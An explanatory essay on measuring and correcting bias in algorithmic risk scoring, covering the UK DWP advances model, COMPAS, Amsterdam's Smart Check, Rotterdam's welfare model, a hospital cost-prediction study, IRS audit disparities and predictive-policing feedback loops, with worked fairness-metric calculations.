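DWP argues that the alternatives to the advances model are worse. Before it introduced the model and other data checks, claimants had to attend an appointment in person to get an advance. Going back to appointments would delay everyone, including the great majority whom the model never flags. DWP also cites the model's advantage over random selection, the one-day median delay and the hidden score. In its assessment, it found "minimal concerns of discrimination". The short delay is a strong argument for the model, at least for claimants who can wait a day.

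DWP compares the model with random selection by combining random samples of high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the combined sample were high-risk requests and DWP had not weighted the results, the model could appear at most twice as effective as the sample. The reported figure is 2.9, so DWP must have weighted the results or sampled both kinds of request at the same rate.

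The published ratios also imply an upper limit on how much fraud the model can find. It flagged the oldest claimants 49.24 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, so even if it flagged all of the oldest claimants, it flagged only about 2% of the younger group. Given the ratios for the other ages, it flagged at most about 4% of all requests. Because it is 2.9 times as effective as random selection, it probably finds no more than about 12% (2.9 × 4%) of the fraudulent requests, and other controls have to catch the rest.

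That fits the modest savings. DWP says the model "contributed to more than halving" advances fraud, but Schofield attributes most of the improvement to the department's controls as a whole. The size of the fall is also uncertain, because the department's estimates of this fraud overlap: £20 million to £85 million in 2021-22 and £0 to £60 million in 2024-25. Trendall asked whether the savings had covered the cost of the model, and DWP did not say.

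Critics doubt that such a small return justifies scoring so many people. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that around a million people were scored in a year, and that DWP's analyses also found disparities in several pilot tools. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that the savings raise "questions about the proportionality of that tool". Her concern is reasonable, but a check that usually delays an honest person by one day does not need a very large benefit to justify it.

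The criticism of the missing data is stronger. DWP tested only one protected characteristic, age. Amnesty International told MPs that DWP "may have effectively created algorithmic systems that are untestable for discrimination", according to Trendall. DWP did consider other sources of data, but it has had time to collect more. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an internal assessment from February 2024 that had already found significant disparities linked to age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP said at the time that it had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment.

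In August 2026 the IMA concluded that the model does not put EU citizens at any increased risk of disadvantage. This is hard to reconcile with a flag ratio of 2.27 for non-UK nationals. The conclusion could be right if EU citizens fare better than other non-UK nationals, if retraining has removed the gap, or if a one-day delay does not count as a disadvantage. The IMA does not say in its public summary which of these applies.

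DWP has also prepared an assessment of the model's effectiveness. On 3 September 2026, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee published a letter about the assessment, DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). The MP who asked about AI referrals the following month also asked for the rates by protected characteristic, but the answer UK Parliament published did not include them.

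### The new model for choosing claims to review

The advances model will probably not remain the only one in use. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reported four more in development or testing in October 2025. According to IBTimes UK, researchers have warned that the model DWP is now testing on existing Universal Credit claims could disadvantage some claimants.

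DWP is better placed to audit this model than the one for advances. The National Audit Office explains that the department examines a statistical sample of Universal Credit claims every year to estimate fraud and error, but does not do this for advance requests. If the department ran the new model on the sampled claims and recorded which ones it would have flagged, it could calculate precision, the detection rate and the false positive rate from cases chosen without the model.

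To compare groups, DWP would also need more information about the people in the sample. An interviewer could ask them the equality questions directly, which should produce more answers than an optional online form. The sample would still include too few people from some minorities, so DWP might have to combine several years of samples or sample those groups more heavily. It could do this before the model selects its first real claimant, and then publish the rates for each group without revealing any of the model's inputs.

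## When measures of fairness conflict: choosing one and correcting the model

The Swedish benefit model was right more often when it flagged parents with a foreign background, but it also wrongly flagged more of those parents. A dispute over an American court tool had already shown that both results can occur together. Researchers then proved that a conflict of this kind is almost unavoidable when the base rate differs between groups.

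### The COMPAS dispute

Northpointe's COMPAS software scores defendants' risk of committing another crime from 1 to 10. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In May 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, compared defendants' scores from 2013 and 2014 with their arrests over the next two years. It counted defendants who scored 5 or more as flagged. The table uses the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

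| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Flag rate | 2,174 of 3,696 (59%) | 854 of 2,454 (35%) |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Detection rate | 1,369 of 1,901 (72%) | 505 of 966 (52%) |
| Precision | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica concluded that the software was biased because, among defendants with no new arrest, it had flagged Black people almost twice as often as white people. Northpointe replied that the score was equally predictive for both groups, and the precision figures broadly support this. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, also found that Black and white defendants with the same score were arrested again at roughly the same rate, a property called calibration.

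ProPublica had compared false positive rates and Northpointe had compared precision, so both were right. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that "from the perspective of the sentencer it might be unbiased", but that a defendant could see it differently.

Northpointe dismissed the error rates the newsroom calculated as having "no practical use to a practitioner". A judge can't apply them to one defendant, since nobody yet knows whether that person will reoffend. But a county deciding whether to buy the score can use them to see who will bear its mistakes.

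ProPublica made two mistakes of its own. In its reply to Northpointe, it wrote that 45% of the Black defendants rated higher risk were misclassified. The correct figure was 37%; 45% was the false positive rate, the share of Black defendants who did not reoffend but were rated higher risk. ProPublica also built its dataset in a way that inflated the number of reoffenders. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) puts the overall base rate at 36.2% instead of 45.1%, but finds that the correction hardly changes the false positive and detection rates. If those rates stay the same, overall precision falls from 61% to about 52%, so the correction makes the software look worse and does not remove the racial gap.

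### Why equal precision leads to unequal errors

With *b*, *d* and *f* again standing for the base rate, detection rate and false positive rate, correct flags make up *bd* of a group. For each correct flag there are (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones, so a precision of 60% means 40 wrong flags for every 60 right ones. Multiplying the two gives wrong flags as a share of the whole group. Dividing by 1 − *b*, the share of people without the trait, gives *f*:

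*f* = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × *d*

Chouldechova used this identity to explain the COMPAS results. It gives a false positive rate of 45% for Black defendants (1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72) and 23% for white defendants (0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52).

The first factor depends only on the base rate, and it is 1.6 times as large for Black defendants. Even if precision and the detection rate had been the same for both groups, the software would have flagged Black defendants with no new arrest 1.6 times as often. Its higher detection rate for Black defendants widened the gap, and its slightly higher precision for them narrowed it a little.

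Northpointe could have equalised both precision and false positive rates only by accepting different detection rates. With a precision of 61% and a false positive rate of 23% in both groups, the software would have to detect 55% of white reoffenders but only 34% of Black ones. Chouldechova found large gaps in error rates at a higher threshold too, so changing the threshold does not avoid the problem.

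Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about the scores themselves. They set three conditions:

- Calibration: of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 30%, 30% have the trait.
- Balance for people without the trait: their average score is the same in both groups.
- Balance for people with the trait: their average score is the same in both groups.

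A score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let *x* be the average score of people without the trait and *y* the average score of people with it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

*b* = (1 − *b*)*x* + *by*, which rearranges to *x* = *b*(1 + *x* − *y*)

If the same *x* and *y* satisfy this equation for two different values of *b*, the bracket must be zero, so *x* is 0 and *y* is 1. Everyone without the trait then scores 0%, and everyone with it scores 100%. If the base rates are equal, an operator can also meet all three conditions by giving everyone the same score, but that score would be useless for choosing whom to check.

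The proof does not depend on where the scores come from, so it also covers caseworkers and judges who estimate risk themselves. But it assumes a yes-or-no outcome. When the outcome is an amount, such as the euros overpaid on a claim, *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that the impossibility holds only under further conditions.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most operators to build a fair system. A caseworker screens every welfare application in the city and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped the model would lead to fewer investigations, a larger share of them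 justified, and less bias.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the original model. The last two rows of the table follow from the others.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
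| Implied base rate | 59.7% | 47.0% |
| Implied detection rate | 59.2% | 44.4% |

To find the base rates, note that wrong flags went to 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants and to 43.88% of those whose applications did not merit investigation. The second group must therefore be 17.68 / 43.88, or 40.3%, of the total, which leaves a base rate of 59.7%. Chouldechova's identity then reproduces the false positive rates:

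- Non-Dutch: 1.482 × 0.500 × 0.592 = 43.9%
- Dutch: 0.888 × 0.656 × 0.444 = 25.9%

As with COMPAS, flags were right somewhat more often in the group with the higher base rate, and people in that group who had done nothing wrong were much more likely to be flagged. The base rates measure how often city staff labelled cases as worth investigating. They do not show that non-Dutch residents are less honest, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

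#### The city's measure and its first test

The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out nationality, gender and age. They also left out postcode because it could act as a proxy. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using a type of algorithm that lets staff see how each input affects the score. Any application that scored above 0.56 was flagged.

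Amsterdam decided to equalise the share of each whole group that is wrongly flagged, which it called the "false positive share", because needless investigations do harm. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure put too much weight on the efficiency of the predictions and too little on their effect on vulnerable groups.

That reasoning is sound, but the chosen measure equalizes wrong flags as a share of everyone in each group, rather than as a share of those who did nothing wrong. If 15% of each group were wrongly flagged, the base rates above would give false positive rates of 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 28% for Dutch ones. Equalizing the false positive rate would have matched the city's aim better.

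In May 2022 the city tested the model on applications from the previous year, and investigators checked the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Leaving out nationality and postcode had not prevented the disparity.

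#### Reweighting the training data

The city responded by reweighting, which makes some training cases count for more than others. Suppose the data contains 100 past cases from each of two groups, and staff labelled 60 non-Western and 40 Western cases as worth investigating. The developers want each group to count as having 50 such cases. They give each of the 60 non-Western cases labelled worth investigating a weight of 50/60, or 0.83, and each of the remaining 40 non-Western cases a weight of 50/40, or 1.25. For the Western group, the 40 cases labelled worth investigating get a weight of 1.25 and the other 60 get 0.83. An input that merely correlates with nationality then predicts the label less well, and the model relies on it less.

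If past caseworkers were too quick to suspect foreigners, reweighting corrects for that. But it trains the model on the wrong frequencies if the groups really differ in how often their applications contain errors, and reweighting provides no way to tell which is the case.

On the test data, reweighting nearly removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants in the city's chosen measure. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and others. The city had not checked results for parents. Its internal tests also suggested that the new model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, so the city went ahead.

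#### The pilot and the end of the project

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, while *Researchworthiness*, the city's public Algorithm Register entry for the system, gives April to July. A flag could now lead to a real investigation, but staff first checked whether it was justified, and a different employee made the final decision on the benefit.

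The model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation. The bias also reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to improve the model. In late November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. The register now lists the system as out of use but still presents more equal treatment as one of the system's advantages.

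#### What probably went wrong

The training data explains the excess flags fairly well. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy" because they came from people the city had already chosen to investigate. In ordinary practice, caseworkers flagged only about 7%. A model trained on such data will score most ordinary applicants too high.

A rough calculation shows the size of the problem. A score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 to 1 in data where half the cases are positive. If only 7% of real applications merited investigation, and nothing else differed, the odds would be

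1.27 × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096 to 1

or a probability of about 9%. The true share is uncertain, since caseworkers may have missed some cases, but the threshold was almost certainly too low. The city could have corrected that by raising it.

A low threshold does not explain why the bias reversed. Reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality, because the city based the weights on past cases that differed from the new applicants. But the gender gap reversed too, and the city had not tried to correct for gender. Chance may also have contributed. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 110 women and 90 men. The ratio would be 1.22, as in the pilot, yet chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in ten. The staff who judged the flags may also have applied different standards in the pilot. The published results are not enough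 to separate these explanations, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

### Does a gain on one measure always cost another?

The theorem shows that certain measures cannot all be exactly equal across groups, but a model that is far from equal on several of them may be able to improve on all of them at once. Lighthouse Reports makes a common overstatement when it compares the choice of measures to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one measure "will always result in increased bias" on another.

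Suppose, for example, that better information let Smart Check detect 50% of the Dutch applications that merited investigation, up from 44%, and cut its false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants from 44% to 40%. If the other error rates stayed the same, every gap between the two groups would shrink.

| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | Original model | With better information |
|---|---|---|
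| Flag rate | 18.5 | 14.3 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 14.1 |
| Detection rate | 14.8 | 9.2 |

The trade-off is much harder to avoid when the operator changes only the thresholds. Raising the threshold for non-Dutch applicants would reduce their false positive rate, but a larger share of the flags on them would normally be correct. That share was already higher than for Dutch applicants, so the gap in false discovery rates would grow.

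A system can often have nearly equal detection rates, precision and false positive rates across groups. Suppose 40% of one group and 30% of another have the trait, and the system detects 60% of those people in each group. If its precision is 70% in the first group and 65% in the second, the false positive rates are 17.1% and 13.8%. None of the three measures differs between the groups by more than five percentage points.

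In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) searched systematically for such combinations. Allowing a five-point margin, they found many that nearly equalise precision, false positive rates and detection rates, as long as the base rates differ by less than 20 points. They then found selections of people in real datasets that met the same limits. However, their program used each person's true outcome to make the selections, information a working model doesn't have. The results show that fair selections exist, but they don't show that a model can be trained to make them.

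A five-point margin can also be far too wide. In a system like Sweden's, which flags fewer than 1% of people, no gap in false positive rates could exceed five points. An operator should base the margin on how many people are affected and what happens to them.

### Choosing a measure by what a flag does

Someone has to decide which inequality matters most, preferably before seeing the results. The consequences of a flag are the best guide.

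| What a flag leads to | Measure to compare first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An investigation, arrest or detention | False positive rate | People who did nothing wrong bear the cost |
| Help, such as extra tuition | Detection rate | People whom the system misses go without |
| An official weighing the score with other evidence | Calibration and precision | The same score should carry the same weight for everyone |
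| A job interview or a college place | Flag rate | The law or the operator may want proportional access |

Chouldechova shows how a gap in false positive rates leads to unequal punishment. Suppose a court adds six months to the penalty of everyone whom COMPAS flags. The false positive rate is 21 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, so among defendants who would not be arrested again, Black defendants would serve an average of 1.3 months more.

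Precision and calibration matter because they affect how people use a score. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if the same score means a higher risk in one group than in another, the person using it has an incentive to treat the groups differently. An official might start to discount flags on one group or trust flags on the other too much.

Equal flag rates, which researchers call "statistical parity", are harder to defend when a flag leads to punishment. If the groups really differ in how often they have the trait, equal flag rates require the operator to pass over riskier people in one group or flag safer people in the other. Equal flag rates make more sense when the differences in recorded outcomes result from unequal treatment.

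An organisation that chooses a main measure still needs to publish the others. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a model as fair, so a model that passes every test on a list may still treat a group badly in a way nobody tested for. Smart Check's results for parents are an example.

### Ways to correct a model

Besides reweighting the training data, an operator can change the thresholds or the inputs.

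Setting a separate threshold for each group is the most direct method. In police face searches, for example, a higher threshold for Black women could lower their false positive rate to that of white women without retraining the model. But the operator must know each person's group when it makes the decision, and two people with the same score may be treated differently because of their race or sex, which may be direct discrimination.

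More elaborate methods adjust a finished model's outputs to bring several measures closer together. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) did this for flag rates, error rates and precision together, with little loss of performance. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) aims instead for flags and non-flags that are each equally reliable across groups. Its decision rules can involve chance, so two people with the same score in the same group might get different results. This is much easier to justify when choosing whom to audit than when choosing whom to jail.

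Removing inputs often achieves less than hoped, as happened in Amsterdam. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) explains that spending patterns, housing and missed medical appointments can reflect a person's ethnicity or poverty, so a model can pick up the same differences without any obvious proxy. *The Pokémon Theorem* adds that an operator who removes all information about group membership also loses predictive ability. Operators can remove only part of it, but the loss grows with the difference in base rates.

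Adding a better input can reduce errors for everyone. If a model flags people with irregular incomes because it cannot distinguish loans from wages, data that separates the two would remove many wrong flags, and the group now being wrongly flagged would benefit most. But collecting more information about people's lives is also more intrusive.

An operator may also be able to change the base rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who decide whether to follow a rule partly because of how the system will treat them. In that model, an operator can bring the groups' base rates together by changing the rewards and penalties. But if following the rule is generally harder for one group, equal precision requires different rewards and penalties for each group, which few courts or voters would accept. When one group makes more mistakes because a welfare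 form is confusing or available only in Dutch, a clearer form would be a gentler way to narrow the gap before a model scores the applications.

The operator should test any corrected model on data that the correction did not alter. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a hiring study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled the data to equalise base rates. The groups then appeared equal on the usual measures, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

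### Whether to score people at all

A model could satisfy every measure in the table above and still be a bad idea. In March 2022, Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, objected that running an algorithm on every application was disproportionate because only about 3% were fraudulent. The committee's earlier comments had persuaded the city to drop age and several other inputs, but it wanted the whole experiment to stop. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, called the project "fundamentally a bad idea" despite its many safeguards.

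Amnesty International goes further in *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026), calling for a ban on such profiling in policing, social security and migration. It argues that governments have no reliable record of who committed fraud or crime, so they train models on substitutes such as arrests and honest mistakes. It also considers comparison with random selection a superficial test, because finding more cases does not prove that society is better off.

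Amnesty is right that better predictions are not enough to justify a system, and that equal error rates do not make up for a badly chosen target. But its claim that these systems "simply" do not predict accurately is too strong. In ProPublica's data, defendants with high COMPAS scores were 3.5 times as likely to reoffend as those with low scores, and the British advances model beats random selection by a similar factor. Both models can still make many errors, but they perform well above chance. The impossibility theorem is also a weak argument for a ban, since caseworkers who replaced the model would face the same conflict between measures.

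Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, thought that Amsterdam's many protocols had obscured political questions, such as what kinds of profiling are justified. The city had worked on Smart Check for years, but the council first heard about it in the month when the pilot had been due to start. If councillors had debated it in 2019, they could have considered other uses for the money. De Zwart suggested spending it on an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. A false positive would then lead to little more than an unnecessary letter, and the city could concentrate on detecting eligible people equally well in every group.

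## Finding where a disparity comes from

A disparity between groups may come from an input, the past cases used for training, the outcome the model predicts, or the system's own results when they are fed back as new data. Measuring the disparity does not show which of these to fix, and in Amsterdam the disparity in Smart Check reversed after the city tried to correct it.

### Inputs and proxies: Rotterdam's welfare model

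From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a model that the consultancy Accenture helped build. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers in an average year, which could mean a request for bank statements or a home visit. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its code. It also obtained the training data, without names, because the city had accidentally left real records in a file of charts.

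The model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, past relationships, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It consisted of 500 decision trees, with each new tree built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Each tree contained up to nine questions, such as whether the person was a woman, and the answers led to a number. The model combined all the numbers into a score between 0 and 1. Nobody can work out the effect of one input by reading 500 trees, so the reporters measured it.

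They made two copies of the data set, changing everyone's sex to male in one and to female in the other, and left everything else the same. They then scored both copies and counted a score in the top tenth as a flag. Each person's two records differed only in sex, so any difference between their scores had to come from that input. The model flagged the female copies 1.25 times as often as the male ones.

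The reporters also compared the real groups in the data, and the two methods gave different answers.

| Trait | Comparing real groups | Changing only this trait |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | Average score 0.01 higher | Average score almost 0.02 higher |
| Parents, compared with the average | Flagged almost 1.7 times as often | Flagged 1.09 times as often (one child) |
| People who had not passed the Dutch language requirement, compared with those who had | Flagged almost twice as often | Flagged over 1.5 times as often |

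Having a child only slightly raised the risk of being flagged. Most of the gap between parents and non-parents came from other inputs that tend to go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. For women, the other inputs partly offset the effect of gender, so an auditor who compared only real groups of women and men would have underestimated how much the model penalised being a woman.

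Changing one trait at a time misses proxies. Smart Check, for example, had no input for nationality, so this test would have found no effect of nationality despite the disparity. To detect proxies, an auditor has to change related inputs together. Rotterdam's model had about 20 inputs on language. When the reporters gave everyone poor Dutch in one copy of the data and good Dutch in the other, the model flagged people in the first copy 2.22 times as often.

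The reporters also compared whole profiles, and the model flagged a migrant mother with money problems more than five times as often as a single Dutch man with the opposite traits. This shows how small effects add up, but it is not an estimate for migrant mothers in general, because the reporters chose traits they already knew would raise the score. Copies can also describe people who are unlikely to exist, such as a man over 60 with a toddler. The reporters found more than 130 rules linking one input to another and changed the linked inputs together, which removed the impossible cases but not all the unlikely ones.

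In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) argue that the city could have identified these biases before it used the model, by examining the list of inputs in the light of Dutch welfare history. Reading the list takes little effort and should come first. Enrolment in a language course is an obvious candidate for a proxy. But a reader can't tell from the list how strongly an input affects the scores, or always in which direction. For example, people recorded as speaking Turkish were less likely than average to be among the highest scorers. Finding less obvious proxies also requires checking which inputs vary together. In Rotterdam, caseworkers often judged that people who had failed the language requirement would take longer to find a job, and that judgement was also an input.

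The model was also not very accurate. The city's own evaluation found it 50% better than random selection. Random checks found that about 21% of recipients had broken a rule, deliberately or not. If the same ratio held for the 1,000 people the model selected, about 315 of them had broken a rule, compared with 210 in a random selection. The other 685 had not. An AI ethicist who reviewed the results for Lighthouse Reports called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh, but 105 more correct flags are a weak justification for using 315 inputs about people's private lives.

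Without outcomes, the reporters could not calculate precision or false positive rates for any group. Young people scored higher, but they may also have broken the rules more often. Even without outcomes, the copies show that the model treated otherwise identical people differently because of their sex. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings. It had changed the inputs four times before it suspended the model in 2021, and it later decided that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

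### Past cases that reached the file by different routes

About half the people in Rotterdam's training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% of people checked at random. The city had collected its cases from random checks, anonymous tips and themed investigations, which might cover all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.

Mixing cases that were selected in different ways can create a disparity even if every investigator is fair. Suppose investigators follow up tips about 100 women and find 50 breaches, then check 100 men in a themed investigation and find 20. A model trained on these cases would rate women as riskier, even if random checks would have found breaches in 21% of each group. Researchers can test for this by comparing the groups using only randomly chosen cases. Rotterdam had such cases, but Lighthouse Reports did not know which ones they were.

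The data also included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880. Age was by far the most important input, so the model's harshest predictions were based on very few examples. Having too little data on some groups is also a likely cause of errors in face matching. Reweighting can correct the proportions without adding the missing examples.

### The wrong target: predicting cost instead of illness

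Developers choose a model's target, the outcome it learns to predict. The outcome that matters is often hard to measure, so they use something similar that is already in the records.

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used model for choosing these patients, using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward anyone with a score in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%. The model predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year without using race as an input, on the assumption that the sickest patients would cost the most.

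The model was fair when judged by cost but not when judged by illness. Black patients with the median score cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, but at the score where the hospital put patients forward automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. This happened because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions. All the patients had insurance, but poorer people may find it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work, and doctors may treat Black patients differently. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

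The study's best-known result is that Black patients' share of the automatic group would rise from 17.7% to 46.5% without the bias. To get this figure, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This method requires knowing how ill everyone turned out to be, so the models they trained on the hospital's own data give a more realistic estimate. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the models predicted cost, and 26.7% when they predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

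Patients chosen by predicted illness accounted for a smaller share of all costs (12.1%) than those chosen by predicted cost (16.5%). A hospital that only wants to find its most expensive patients might reasonably keep predicting cost, but the programme was meant to help people with complex needs. The number of conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, because people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses.

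Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if those predicted to have the most health conditions had been chosen. Changing the algorithm's target reduced the bias much more. The business school Chicago Booth reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then developed a target that combined cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

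### Which unpaid tax to look for

The US Internal Revenue Service does not record taxpayers' race, so Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated it from first names, surnames and neighbourhoods for about 148 million tax returns from 2014. They then calculated the racial gap in audit rates in two ways. Counting each taxpayer as partly Black, according to the estimated probability, underestimates the gap, while fitting a straight line between that probability and the audit rate overestimates it. They confirmed the direction of both errors using North Carolina voter records, which state people's race, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

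By these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The difference was 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points, in a year when the IRS audited about 0.5% of all returns. Most of the gap was among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers with low and moderate incomes that is larger for those with children. Software selected most of these audits.

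The researchers first checked whether differences in underpayment explained the disparity. Black claimants tended to underpay more, but the IRS still audited them more often than other claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts. The researchers then used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers to simulate other ways of selecting claimants to audit. "Perfect knowledge" in the table means choosing the returns with the largest errors, as if the IRS knew the errors in advance.

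| How the IRS selects EITC claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual audits, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Overclaims of credits, with perfect knowledge | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Underpayment of any kind, with perfect knowledge | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The disparity arose mostly because the IRS's main selection program looked for people who had overclaimed credits, often for a child who did not meet the rules. Black claimants made that error more often, perhaps partly because the rules fit some families badly. For example, an unmarried partner who helps to support a child may not be allowed to claim for that child. The largest underpayments came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the credit, and these people were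 disproportionately not Black. Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize overclaimed credits.

Prediction errors also contributed. Perfect predictions of the same target would have reduced the gap from 1.96 percentage points to 1.08. Missing data probably caused some of the errors. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a child belongs to the person claiming, and those records lacked the father's details much more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers. The researchers could not publish details of the real selection model, so this part of the explanation is less certain than the effect of the target.

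Cost helps explain why the IRS might prefer its existing target. Auditing an EITC claimant with substantial business income costs about $370 in staff time, compared with about $23 for other EITC audits. Selecting claimants by predicted total underpayment would raise the share of the more expensive audits from 3% to 93%, and the average cost from about $33 to $345. The average audit would also find $10,164 instead of $5,952, far more than enough to cover the added cost. But without more staff time, the IRS could do only about a tenth as many EITC audits. The new target would also reverse the racial gap. The IRS would audit non-Black claimants almost four times as often as Black claimants, a wider gap than their actual underpayments would justify.

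### What the IRS has changed

The head of the IRS acknowledged the disparity in May 2023. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), reports that the division responsible for most audits of the credit started 86,521 in 2024, down from 183,607 the year before. But if audits fell by the same proportion for everyone, Black claimants would still be about three times as likely as others to face one.

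The IRS also introduced a new scoring model and began testing another to detect false business expenses. The agency filled in many of the missing parents' Social Security numbers, though it still lacks fathers' numbers more often for Black and Hispanic families. By May 2025 it had no results to report and had not set a goal for reducing the gap, but it agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

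A lack of money and staff may limit what the IRS does next. GAO, the office that audits the government for Congress, reports in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that later laws removed about two-thirds of the extra funding the IRS received in 2022. One IRS research group lost 63 employees who had worked on AI. Hood reported in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (September 2026) that audits still focused overwhelmingly on those two groups.

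### Feedback: when records follow the patrols

A system that learns from its own results can preserve a disparity long after its cause has gone. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police happened to patrol district A more last month, so 60% of that month's recorded crimes came from there. The police have ten patrols, and each records ten crimes a month wherever it goes. The table shows district A's share of recorded crime under three arrangements.

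| Month | Patrols follow last month's shares | Eight patrols go to the district with more records | Patrols follow the shares, and residents of each district report 50 more crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 55% |
| 2 | 60% | 80% | 52.5% |
| 3 | 60% | 80% | 51% |

In the first arrangement, the false difference never disappears. In the second it grows, and the police could point to 80 recorded crimes in A as proof that the patrols were in the right place. In the third it fades, because residents' reports do not depend on where the patrols go. In real districts, patrols may also deter crime, and people who distrust the police may not report it.

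The best-known evidence for feedback in predictive policing is a simulation in *To Predict and Serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which ran a published version of the PredPol algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. The algorithm would have directed police towards Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although survey data suggested that both groups used drugs at similar rates. When Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, it predicted still more crime there. Drug crime is close to a worst case because police mostly find it by looking for it, and PredPol's makers have said that they leave it out. Burglaries should produce a weaker loop because victims usually report them.

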